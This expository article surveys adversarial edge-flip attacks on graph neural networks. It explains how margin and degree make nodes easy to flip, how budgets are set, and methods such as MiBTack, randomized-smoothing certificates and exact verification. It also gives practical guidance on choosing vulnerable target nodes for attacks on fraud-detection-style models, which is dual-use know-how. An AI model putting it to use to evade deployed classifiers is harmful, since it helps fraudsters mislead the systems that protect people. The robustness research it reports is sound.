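# Choosing vulnerable target nodes in adversarial attacks on graphs

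## What makes a node easy to flip?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Examples of graphs include papers joined by citations and bank accounts joined by payments. A GNN labels a node using the node's own features and those of the nodes around it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default choice for any data with this relational structure, with uses from recommendation and fraud detection to weather forecasting.

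Because the model relies on a node's neighbours, an attacker who cannot alter the model or the node's features may still change the node's predicted label by changing its neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters in a credit-scoring system who evade detection by faking connections to several customers with good credit. The number of fake connections needed varies greatly from node to node. Much of this variation depends on how many neighbours the node already has and how clearly the model prefers its current label.

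### How a GCN labels a node

In node classification, every node belongs to one of several classes. The model is given the whole graph, all the features, and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the remaining labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard GNN, and tested it on citation networks that researchers still use. One of these, Cora, has 2,708 papers in seven subject classes and a feature vector for each paper built from the words in it. It has 5,429 citation links, so the average paper has about four. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class.

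Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $X$ for the matrix of features, one row per node. The GCN joins every node to itself, so that a node's own features count too, and then scales each entry by the degrees of the two nodes involved (a node's degree is its number of edges):

$$\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix holding each node's degree plus one. For two joined nodes $u$ and $v$ the entry of $\hat{A}$ works out as $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. Multiplying the features by $\hat{A}$ therefore replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, in which a neighbour with many edges of its own gets less weight. A two-layer GCN mixes twice:

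$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and softmax turns each node's class scores into probabilities without changing their order. After two rounds of mixing, a node's label reflects the features of nodes up to two steps away. According to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), two layers remain the usual choice because repeated averaging in deeper GCNs makes nodes too alike.

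An attacker wants to know how much each possible change of edges would move a node's scores, and the ReLU in the middle makes that awkward to compute. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, simply left it out. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the scores before the softmax become

$$\hat{A}^2XW$$

The product $XW$ stays fixed when edges change, so an attack on the graph's structure acts only through $\hat{A}^2$. A simplified stand-in like this is called a surrogate model, and the model under attack is called the victim model. The simplification weakens the attack surprisingly little. When Zügner and colleagues used the linear surrogate to choose changes to Cora's edges and features, then trained an ordinary GCN on the altered graph, the share of target nodes it classified correctly fell from 90% to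 1%. Eight years later, Mafi and colleagues started from the same linear form to study changes to features.

### What the attacker may do

The basic move in this literature is the edge flip, which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. The attacker wants to change the label of a target node, and the node at the other end of an edge flipped at the target is called the anchor node. An indirect attack leaves the target's own edges alone and works through its neighbours, which is much harder. In the Cora experiment, indirect attacks through five randomly chosen neighbours left 67% of the targets with correct labels, compared with 1% for direct attacks.

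A budget $\Delta$ caps the number of flips, partly to keep the changes hard to notice. With $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix, the constraint reads

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Researchers set the budget $\Delta$ in different ways. Zügner and colleagues gave each target a budget equal to its degree plus two, reasoning that well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* that a common limit for attacks on a whole graph is 5% of all edges.

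A targeted attack tries to change the label of one chosen node, while a global attack tries to change as many predictions as possible. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) formulate both as choosing the edge flips that maximise a loss over a set of attacked nodes, within the budget. The attack is targeted if the set contains only one node. A targeted attack can use the whole budget on that node, whereas a global attack has to divide it among many, so edge flips used on a robust node are unavailable for more vulnerable ones.

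How easily a node flips also depends on when the attack happens. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed, and a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from altered data. Researchers disagree somewhat about which is more sensible to study. Zügner and colleagues argued for poisoning because, in ordinary node classification, the test nodes are already in the training graph and the owner would retrain the model when the graph changes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues study evasion, but they train on part of the graph and add the remaining nodes later, because a model that had seen the entire clean graph could achieve perfect robustness by memorising it.

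Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters, the graph and the labels. A gray-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but uses the training data and labels to train a surrogate model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, and can only look at the graph and query the model. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) chose the gray-box setting for their large comparison of attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, and regard full white-box access as often unrealistic.

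### Margin and robustness

The classification margin measures how clearly the model prefers a node's label. For a node $v$ with class $y$ and class scores $z_{v,c}$,

$$M_v = z_{v,y} - \max_{c\neq y} z_{v,c}$$

which is the score of class $y$ minus the score of the next best class. If $y$ is the true class, a negative margin means that the model already has the node wrong. An attacker often lacks the true labels and puts the predicted class in their place, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues do; the margin is then the gap between the two highest scores and cannot fall below zero. Some authors compute it from probabilities and others from the raw scores before the softmax, so a margin of 0.3 in one paper need not mean the same as 0.3 in another.

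*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) defines a node's robustness as the smallest number of edge flips that makes the model misclassify it. A robustness of 3 means that some set of three flips causes a misclassification and no smaller set does. The paper counts only flips of edges that connect to the target. If indirect flips also counted, the number could only stay the same or go down.

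*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a yes-or-no version of the same idea. It defines a model as robust for a target node if no permitted change to the graph alters the node's predicted class, and reduces the check to finding the worst margin that any permitted change can produce. If both definitions allow the same kinds of flips, a node of robustness 3 passes the check at a budget of 2 and fails it at a budget of 3.

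Computing a node's margin takes a single run of the model. Measuring its robustness requires a search over combinations of edges, which is itself a problem on real graphs. The margin would therefore be a convenient substitute for robustness, and a small example shows to what extent it can serve as one.

### Four nodes and five edges

Consider a single-layer model with two classes, where each node has one number between −1 and 1, its score for class one minus its score for class two. The model takes the unweighted mean $m$ of these numbers over a node and its $d$ neighbours, and predicts class one if $m$ is positive and class two if it is negative. Suppose $m$ is positive, so that it is also the node's margin.

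Now an attacker adds $k$ fake neighbours, each with a score of −1, the most hostile value available. Before the attack the $d+1$ scores added up to $m(d+1)$. Afterwards there are $d+1+k$ scores, and their mean is

$$\frac{m(d+1)-k}{d+1+k}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator alone, and the label flips when

$$k > m(d+1)$$

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the node's robustness. Removing edges would not lower it, since a removal takes one neighbour's score out of the sum, that score is at most 1, and an added neighbour at −1 already does as much damage. Here are four nodes under this rule:

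| Node | Degree $d$ | Margin $m$ | $m(d+1)$ | Fake edges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 7 |
| D | 20 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1 |

A and C have the same margin, but C takes seven times as many edges to flip because its twenty real neighbours dilute the effect of each fake one. A and B have the same degree and differ only in margin. D has as many neighbours as C, but they are so evenly split that a single edge flips it. An attacker who chose targets by degree alone would miss it. The number of edges needed depends on margin × (degree + 1), so neither margin nor degree is a reliable guide on its own.

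Suppose the attacker has a budget of five edges for the whole graph. Adding one edge to A, one to D and three to B flips all three labels. Adding one edge to each node flips only A and D. B drops from 0.9 to 0.425 and C from 0.3 to about 0.24, and the remaining edge is not enough to flip either. Adding all five edges to C flips nothing, because C only drops to 0.05, just above zero.

Nodes like A and D are common in at least two real graphs, the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible single edge flip at every node. Adding one edge was enough to change the labels of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Removing one edge was enough for only about 14% in either network, and allowing both kinds of flip changed the labels of no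 more nodes than additions alone. An attacker who adds edges can pick the most damaging anchor in the entire graph, whereas one who removes them can choose only among the target's existing neighbours.

These percentages suggest a model more fragile than the one in the example. One Cora node changed label after a single edge was added, although it had twelve edges and every node within two steps shared its class. Chen and colleagues explain such results with the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics of the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an average arbitrarily far. A single bad input can do this to a weighted mean, however many good inputs there are, if its value has no limit. In the example, a high degree protects C because a fake neighbour's value cannot go below −1. Real features have limits too, but an anchor's value can lie much further towards the wrong class than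 the ordinary neighbours' values lie towards the correct one. One edge to such an anchor can then have the same effect as several edges to less extreme nodes.

The 80% figure is at the high end, however. Ngo and colleagues ran seven evasion attacks on a GCN trained on Cora, with a budget of one edge, and the attacks flipped between 13% and 32% of the targets. Most of these attacks used a surrogate model to choose the edge instead of trying every edge on the victim model, and the targets deliberately included the nodes with the highest degrees and the largest margins. Either difference would lower the percentage. A large share of nodes in these networks can therefore be flipped with one edge, but the size of that share depends on the victim model, the search method and the choice of targets.

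### What the example leaves out

A real GCN has two layers, so the anchor's contribution is itself an average. The fake edge brings the target's own features into that average, which weakens the anchor's effect. But the anchor's features also enter the target's first-layer average, so they reach the final score by more than one route. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) analysed a linear GNN that takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours twice, which is very close to the model in the example. They proved that in graphs where neighbours mostly share a class, a flip helps the attacker only if it connects the target to other classes or cuts it off from its own, and that direct flips have a larger effect than indirect ones. This supports the direction of the example but doesn't test the role of degree, because the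 proof assumes that the nodes around the target all have the same degree.

The example also assumes that each edge flip affects only one target. But if an attacker joins two weak nodes of opposite classes, each becomes the other's fake neighbour, and that single flip may change both labels. Changing the labels of a group can therefore take fewer edge flips than the sum of its members' robustness values. Flips can also interfere with each other. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges for which flipping either one alone lowers the loss while flipping both raises it, or the reverse, which a simple sum like $m(d+1)-k$ cannot reproduce.

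How easily a node flips also depends on how the model weights its fake neighbour. After A receives a fake neighbour, it has three edges, and the plain mean gives that neighbour a weight of one quarter. Under the GCN formula, the weight depends on how many edges the anchor has. If the anchor has two edges, counting the new one, its weight is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 3}$, or about 0.29. If it has twenty, its weight is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 21}$, or about 0.11. Two anchors with identical features can therefore differ in their influence on A by a factor of more than two, and a node that one edge from a low-degree anchor would flip may need three from high-degree anchors.

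### Who needs to know which nodes are weak

A global attacker who may change 5% of Cora's edges can make only 271 changes in a graph of 2,708 nodes, or one for every ten nodes. Most nodes will receive none, so the attacker's main decision is which nodes to leave out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues attacked nodes one at a time with an existing targeted attack and found that the majority needed only a few fake edges. They then examined where earlier global attacks had placed their edges and concluded that more of the budget could have gone to nodes that a single edge would flip. Their method, Partial Graph Attack (PGA), uses filters on degree and margin to pick its targets before it picks any edges.

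An attack can also waste budget on nodes that are already misclassified. As Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out, if the attack maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, it keeps gaining from making a wrong prediction more wrong. In the example, it would use a second and third edge on A instead of attacking B.

These differences also matter when testing a model, because the choice of target nodes can decide the result. Most studies copy the selection in Zügner and colleagues: the ten correctly labelled nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and twenty at random. Degree is not a criterion, and a random draw from a sparse citation network will include few well-connected nodes. When Ngo and colleagues added the highest-degree nodes as a separate group, the average misclassification rates for that group were between 5% and 28%, even on models with no defence. A test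 set full of nodes like A and D makes the attack look strong and the model weak, while one full of nodes like C does the opposite.

The budget can distort a test too. With a budget of degree plus two, the attacker in the example flips every node, because $m$ never exceeds 1 and so $m(d+1)$ is always less than $d+2$. Zügner and colleagues report similar results. After the attack, 0.3% of targets with one to five edges kept a correct label, as did 5% of those with a hundred or more. A test with this budget barely distinguishes a node that one edge can flip from one that needs seven. The budget may also be large enough to change a node's true class, in which case the model would be right to switch its label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined synthetic graphs in which the true class depends partly on a node's edges. In one setting, a budget of degree plus two was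 large enough to change the true class of 99.4% of targets. Because nodes vary in how many flips they require, Zhang and colleagues drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest number for each node.

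## How is a node's robustness measured?

A robustness of 3 means that some set of three edge flips changes the node's label and no smaller set does. One working example proves the first part, but proving the second requires ruling out every single flip and every pair. The largest connected part of Cora, for example, has 2,485 nodes, so a target there has 2,484 possible direct flips, about 3.1 million pairs of flips and about 2.6 billion triples.

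Most methods give only an upper or a lower bound on a node's robustness. An attack that succeeds with $k$ flips gives an upper bound of $k$. A certificate proves that no set of $K$ or fewer flips changes the label, so it gives a lower bound of $K+1$. Exact verification finds the value itself. As *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* stresses, a failed attack usually gives no bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. The exception is an attack that tries every possible set of flips.

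### Trying every edge

When an attacker can flip only one edge, it is feasible to test every possible flip, as in the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues described earlier. Each run of the model labels the nodes at both ends of the flipped edge, so testing all of Cora takes about 3.1 million runs.

A node's robustness is exactly 1 if flipping a single edge changes its label, and at least 2 if no flip does, provided that only direct flips count in the second case. Adding one edge could change the label of roughly 80% of nodes in Cora and 85% in Citeseer, so these nodes have robustness 1. Allowing removals as well changed no further labels, so the remaining nodes have robustness of at least 2, and a search for nodes of robustness 1 in these two networks could skip removals.

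Chen and colleagues also recorded each node's purity, the share of nodes within two steps that have the same class as the node. Earlier work had found that nodes with high degree and high purity were harder to attack. Most nodes in both networks have high purity, but one edge was enough to flip most of them. A likely reason is that purity describes only the neighbours a node already has. High purity limits the damage from removing a neighbour, because the remaining ones still agree, but it doesn't limit the influence of a new neighbour.

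Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical beyond one edge flip. If a run of the model takes a millisecond, trying all single flips at one target takes 2.5 seconds, all pairs 51 minutes, and all triples about a month.

### Searching for the smallest attack

Zhang and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with one that follows gradients. Their method, MiBTack (short for minimum-budget topology attack), looks for the fewest direct flips that make the model misclassify a target $v$:

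$$\min_{\delta\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad M_v(\delta) < 0$$

The vector $\delta$ has one entry for each of the graph's $N$ nodes. An entry is 1 if the attack flips the edge between that node and the target. $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of ones, and $M_v(\delta)$ is the target's classification margin after the flips, computed from probabilities.

Most attacks solve the reverse problem of reducing the margin as far as possible within a fixed limit on the number of flips. This is easier because the limit is a simple constraint. In MiBTack's problem, the constraint depends on the output of the whole GNN, and the set of flips that satisfies it can have a very irregular shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore solve the easier problem repeatedly while adjusting the limit.

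The search begins by choosing a direction. A target in a graph with seven classes has six wrong classes it could end up in, and the one with the second-highest probability may not be the easiest to reach. One Cora node, for example, had a probability of 0.857 for its own class, 0.055 for the runner-up and 0.036 for the class after that, which says little about which of them is closer in terms of edges. MiBTack therefore tests every wrong class with a single flip, chosen to shrink the gap between the true class and that wrong class as much as possible. It starts from the flip that produced the largest drop, with a budget $\Delta$ of 1, and then repeats four steps:

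1. Treat the entries of $\delta$ as numbers between 0 and 1, compute the gradient of the margin with respect to each, and move $\delta$ a set distance in the direction that lowers the margin.
2. Keep only the $\Delta$ largest entries. To do this, subtract the next-largest entry from all of them, set negative results to 0 and cap the rest at 1.
3. Turn every entry that is still above 0 into a full flip, and run the model on the resulting graph.
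4. If the model now misclassifies the target, save the flips if they are the fewest so far, and shrink the budget. If it doesn't, enlarge the budget.

Steps 1 and 2 together are projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under a constraint that takes a step, then moves back to the nearest allowed point. The budget falls to the smaller of $\Delta-1$ and $0.9\Delta$ after a success, and rises to the larger of $\Delta+1$ and $1.1\Delta$ after a failure. It therefore changes by one edge at a time while small, and by two when it reaches 20.

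Node C from the earlier example needs seven fake edges. If the gradient steps pick good anchors, the search fails at budgets of one to six, succeeds at seven, drops to six, fails, and returns to seven. Crossing the boundary repeatedly gives the search several chances to find a better combination at each budget. After the first crossing, MiBTack runs for up to 800 more iterations with gradually smaller steps, although Zhang and colleagues found that it settled in fewer than 200. If a single flip works, it stops at once, since no attack can use fewer.

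MiBTack's result is still an upper bound on the number of flips needed. MiBTack checks on the model that its flips work, but its gradient-based search may have missed a smaller set. How far the bound is above the true minimum depends on the search. For 250 targets in Cora, MiBTack needed 330 edges in total. Without the initial test of the wrong classes, it needed 364 for the same targets and GCN, and a version with greedy search instead of PGD needed 385. At least 34 of the 364 edges were therefore unnecessary, and some of the 330 may be as well.

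MiBTack also needs white-box access because it computes gradients from the victim model's parameters. An attacker who runs it on a surrogate measures the surrogate's robustness rather than the victim's. Such attacks also usually need memory for every pair of nodes, although Zhang and colleagues point to existing methods that could avoid this. The measured value holds for a model whose weights stay fixed. If the owner retrains on the altered graph, edge flips that barely cross the decision boundary may stop working. For poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues had to require a more confident misclassification, which took more edge flips.

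### What the measured values show

With a robustness value for each node, researchers can check the usual signs of weakness. In both Cora and Citeseer, Zhang and colleagues found that robustness rises with degree, but with many exceptions. A large group of nodes lies well below the trend line, and each of them needs fewer flips than half its number of neighbours. Node D in the earlier example is an extreme case, with twenty neighbours and a robustness of 1.

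The same tendency appears between graphs. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, has an average degree of about 27, compared with about 4 in the connected part of Cora. MiBTack needed 7.8 edges per target in Polblogs and 1.3 in Cora. Degree may not fully explain the difference, since Polblogs also has no node features and only two classes.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the nodes by robustness and divided them into ten equal groups. For each group, they compared the GCN's accuracy with its average confidence, the probability it gave to the class it predicted. Both rose with robustness. In the groups whose predictions were easiest to flip, confidence was higher than accuracy, so the model was overconfident about the nodes an attacker would want to target. In the more robust groups, it was underconfident.

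Part of this pattern may follow from the definition of robustness. A node that the model already misclassifies needs no edge flips, so if such nodes count as having robustness 0, they all fall in the least robust groups and lower accuracy there, whatever the model's confidence. The definition doesn't explain the rise in confidence as easily, which suggests that confident predictions do tend to take more edge flips to overturn. But this is a tendency across groups, and a confident prediction for one node could still depend on very few neighbours.

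### Certificates from random noise

Certificates can show that a node is safe, which no attack search can do. The most widely applicable kind comes from randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extended it to graphs in a form that works with any GNN.

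The method takes an ordinary model $f$, called the base model, and builds a new one around it. It makes many noisy copies of the graph, and in each copy it keeps the state of every node pair (edge or no edge) with probability $\beta$ and flips it with probability $1-\beta$. The base model labels the target in each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the output of the smoothed model $g$:

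$$g(s) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(s\oplus\epsilon)=c\big)$$

Here $s$ is the list of zeros and ones for the pairs that an attacker may change, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $s\oplus\epsilon$ is the list after the noise has flipped some of its entries.

The noise gives a guarantee because the attacked graph and the clean graph can produce the same noisy copies. Suppose an attacker flips one pair. A noisy copy of the clean graph shows that pair in its attacked state only if the noise flips it, which has probability $1-\beta$. A noisy copy of the attacked graph shows the same state if the noise leaves the pair alone, which has probability $\beta$. The attack therefore makes such copies $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times as likely.

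In the worst case, every vote against the target's label came from such copies. If those votes had a share $q$ before the attack, their share afterwards is $q\beta/(1-\beta)$, and the label keeps its majority as long as

$$q < \frac{1-\beta}{2\beta}$$

Wang, Jia and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7 by default, which limits $q$ to about 21%, so no single flip can change a label that has at least 79% of the votes. Protection against more flips requires a larger majority. For the general case, they sort all possible noisy graphs by how much the attack changes their probability, and assume that the votes are distributed in the way that most helps the attacker. The node's certified perturbation size $K$ is the largest number of flips for which the label still wins under this assumption. They also prove that $K$ is the largest size that can be certified from the votes alone, because for any larger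 number of flips, there is a base model with the same vote shares for which the label would lose or tie.

The true vote shares are unknown because there are too many possible noisy graphs to run the model on all of them. Wang, Jia and colleagues estimate the shares by running the model on 10,000 noisy copies of the graph, then replace each estimate with a cautious bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being false.

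The guarantee weakens quickly with fewer runs. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) use certificates to guide attacks, giving nodes with small certified sizes more weight in the attack loss. To save time, they use only 200 noisy graphs for evasion attacks, with $\beta = 0.999$ and 90% confidence. By the inequality above, certifying even one flip at this noise level takes more than 99.95% of the votes. If all 200 votes agree, the lower confidence bound on the vote share is only about 98.9%, and reaching the threshold would take about 4,600 unanimous votes. For poisoning attacks, where each vote requires training a new model, they use 20 noisy graphs. Sizes computed from such small samples can't serve as guarantees, and at most give the attacker a rough score for each node.

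### Why a certificate may not describe the original model

Even with enough samples, the guarantee covers only the voting model $g$. The base model $f$, run once on the real graph, may still change its predicted label after a single flip.

The two can be far apart, as results on Cora show. Wang, Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the smoothed model labels correctly and whose certified size is at least a given number. They tested a smoothed GCN on 100 nodes, with 50,000 noisy copies per node and changes only to the target's own edges. Its certified accuracy was 0.55 against 5 flips, 0.50 against 10 and 0.49 against 15. About half of these nodes were thus provably safe from 15 flips, whereas Chen and colleagues could change an ordinary GCN's predictions for 80% of nodes in the same network with one flip each.

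The noise accounts for much of this difference. With $\beta = 0.7$, each of a Cora node's 2,707 possible edges flips with probability 0.3. A node with about four real neighbours loses one of them on average and gains around 800 random ones. Among so many random edges, neither fifteen more fake edges nor the real ones matter much. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe the limiting case of $\beta = 0.5$, where the noisy graph is completely random. Certified accuracy then stays the same for any number of flips, because the model can learn only from the features.

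Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) had already addressed this problem in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. Real graphs have far more absent edges than present ones, so noise that flips both with the same probability mostly adds edges. They calculated that in Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers and an average degree of 6, even a 1% chance of flipping each pair of nodes adds about 28 random edges per node. Their noise instead adds an absent edge with probability $p_+$ and deletes an existing one with a separate probability $p_-$.

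A calculation with their formulas shows why this helps. With $p_+$ at 0.001, the noise adds about three random edges per node in Cora-ML. If $p_-$ is also 0.001, the label needs 99.95% of the votes to be safe from one fake edge, as in the previous case. If $p_-$ is 0.6, about 83% is enough, because the noise deletes the fake edge from 60% of the copies and the edge can't change the result of the vote by itself. The noise also deletes 60% of the real edges, so the base model has to label the target from fewer neighbours.

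A small certified size doesn't reliably tell an attacker that a node is vulnerable. A few well-chosen flips may be enough to change the node's label, but the size may also be small because the sample was too small or because the base model handles random noise poorly, even though no small set of flips would fool it on the real graph. A large certified size can overstate the node's robustness if the victim doesn't use smoothing, since the protection may come entirely from the vote.

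### Exact verification

Exact verification checks the original model's robustness with certainty, but it works only for small networks and limited kinds of change. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool called Roblight that combines quickly computed bounds with a search.

Roblight first marks every edge the attacker may change as unknown. Then, layer by layer, it computes the lowest and highest value that each node's features could take across all states of the unknown edges. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from five neighbours, and the attacker may delete up to two of these edges. At least three remain, so the sum lies between $1+2+3=6$ and 15. The next layer uses these ranges to compute its own. If the lowest possible score of the target's class in the last layer is still above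 the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed attack can change the label.

The ranges are often too wide to show whether the node is robust, because they combine the worst case for each feature, and there may be no single graph that produces all of those worst cases at once. Roblight then picks one unknown edge, usually close to the target, and splits the problem into two branches. In one branch the edge keeps its original state, and in the other it flips and uses one unit of the budget. Roblight computes new ranges in each branch, which are narrower because one more edge is known. It also runs the model on the graph in which all remaining unknown edges keep their original state. If the model gives the target a different label on that graph, Roblight has found an attack. Otherwise it splits again.

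In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every unknown edge. Lu and colleagues prove that deciding robustness is coNP-complete, so it is unlikely that any algorithm could always avoid this growth. In practice, the bounds cut off most branches early. Lu and colleagues tested networks with four layers and 32 hidden features per layer on directed graphs, where a node receives information only along incoming edges. The attacker could delete edges but not add any. Testing each of Cora's 2,708 nodes at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave 10,832 problems. Roblight solved all of them for networks that average over neighbours, taking an average of 0.11 seconds per problem.

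GNNEV, the tool from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, solved 7,473 of the same problems within the limit of 300 seconds each, taking 24 seconds on average for those. It translates the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver, starting with the last layer and adding earlier ones only if necessary. Roblight is faster, according to the paper, but GNNEV can also handle changes to node features.

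Roblight can find the exact number of deletions that a node withstands as well. Adding one gives the number needed to change its label. For the averaging network on Cora, with a limit of 600 seconds per node, the results were:

| Deletions needed | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 535 |
| 2 | 356 |
| 3 | 212 |
| 4 | 97 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 6 or more | 37 |
| Robust to deletions | 1,422 |
| No answer in time | 2 |

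Nodes that needed one or two deletions took about a hundredth of a second each. The hardest node that Roblight solved needed 11 deletions and took 166 seconds.

About 20% of nodes have robustness 1 here, compared with the 14% that Chen and colleagues could flip with one removal. The two figures come from different models, and Roblight's attacker could also delete edges further from the target. More than half of the nodes withstood any number of deletions, but this doesn't always mean that the model's prediction is well supported, since a paper with no incoming edges, for example, has nothing for the attacker to delete.

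The restriction to deletions matters because additions flipped more than five times as many nodes as removals in Chen and colleagues' search. Adding one edge may still flip a node that no deletion can. GNNEV allows additions, but only from a set of candidate edges chosen in advance, and its running time grows quickly with the size of that set. In the experiments, the set contained a few randomly sampled candidates for each node. An attack that GNNEV finds among the candidates gives an upper bound on the node's robustness. If GNNEV proves that no attack exists, the proof covers only those candidates, which may not include the most damaging anchor in the graph.

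Both tools also verify networks that combine neighbours by a plain sum, maximum or mean, so their results don't carry over directly to a GCN, which weights neighbours by degree. The networks they verify are also small. Lu and colleagues knew of no tool that had reported exact results for more than four layers or more than 32 hidden features per layer.

### Choosing between the methods

The four methods differ in what they prove and what they need. The compute figures in this table are for Cora, with the settings described above.

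| Method | What the result proves | Access needed | Cost per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive single-edge search | Robustness is 1, or is at least 2, for direct flips | Predicted labels | About 2,500 model runs |
| MiBTack | Robustness is no higher than the number found | Parameters and gradients | Usually under 200 iterations |
| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed model withstands $K$ flips, with high probability | The base model's predicted labels | 10,000 model runs or more |
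| Exact verification | The exact robustness, within the allowed kinds of flip | Parameters | Usually seconds or less, sometimes minutes |

An attacker mainly needs an upper bound on a node's robustness. If two flips provably change its classification, the node is a good target even if one would have been enough. MiBTack is the natural choice for an attacker who has the model's parameters. An attacker who can only query the model could use the exhaustive search, although 2,500 queries about a single node might attract attention.

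Combining an attack with an exhaustive search can give a node's exact robustness even where exact verification is infeasible. If MiBTack finds an attack with one edge, the node's robustness is 1. If it finds one with two edges, and an exhaustive search shows that no single edge works, the robustness for direct flips is 2. MiBTack needed an average of 1.3 edges per target in Cora, so these two cases must cover most of the nodes it attacked, and a few thousand model runs per node would be enough to determine their robustness.

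A few thousand runs for one node take little compute, but a global attacker has to compare every node in the graph. Pubmed, another common citation network, has 19,717 nodes, and testing every single-edge change would take about 194 million runs, each on a larger graph. Degree and margin are much less accurate guides, but an attacker can get both for every node by running the model once and counting edges.

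## How do degree and margin filters choose the targets?

The global attack PGA selects its targets by degree and margin instead of measured robustness. Before changing any edge, it discards the nodes that look hard to flip and those that are probably misclassified already, then uses its whole budget on the rest. Zhu and colleagues, who designed PGA, chose degree and margin after comparing them with three other node properties.

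### Evidence for the two signs

They first ran a global attack on a GCN, using projected gradient descent (PGD) as MiBTack does for single targets. Among the nodes that the GCN had labelled correctly, some changed label and some did not. Zhu and colleagues then tested how well five properties predicted which group a node was in:

- its degree
- its classification margin
- its PageRank, which is high if a random walk along the edges often visits the node
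- its eigenvector centrality, which is high if the node's neighbours are themselves central
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them

They left out properties that take long to compute, such as betweenness centrality, which depends on shortest paths throughout the graph.

Zhu and colleagues ranked the five properties using three methods. A decision tree splits the nodes at thresholds and scores each property by how well its splits separate the groups. ANOVA compares the difference between the group averages with the spread inside each group. Mutual information measures how much knowing the property reduces uncertainty about the group. Margin and degree ranked highest in most cases. They also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on each pair of properties, using 66% of the nodes for training and the rest for validation.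 Degree and margin were the best pair in most cases.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups show which nodes one attack flipped, not how robust the nodes are. A global attack has a limited budget, so a weak node that received no edges counts as stable. If the gradients steer the attack towards nodes with small margins, those nodes will dominate the flipped group even if others would have been just as easy to flip. Zhu and colleagues also found that the nodes flipped by a second global attack, GreedyRBCD, had lower degrees and smaller margins than the stable ones, but that attack follows gradients too. PageRank's lower rank is also weak evidence. On an undirected graph, how often a random walk visits a node depends mostly on its degree, so a decision tree that has already split on degree gains little from PageRank.

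Two other experiments also found low-degree nodes easier to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018), every node in Cora was a potential target, and the budget for each was its degree plus three edge flips. The attack caused about 78% of nodes to be misclassified on average, and low-degree nodes were the easiest targets. But their budget was larger relative to their degree, since a node with one edge got four flips while a node with fifty edges got 53. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which adds fake nodes to the graph, avoided this problem in its experiment on degree by using four fake nodes and ten edges throughout. High-degree targets were still more robust in general.

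More recently, Ngo and colleagues found that in Cora, the misclassification rate averaged over their attacks was nearly 90% for nodes with one edge and negligible for nodes with 14 or 15. When they used degree as one of the criteria for choosing test targets, instead of choosing them at random, measured attack performance fell by 9.8% on average.

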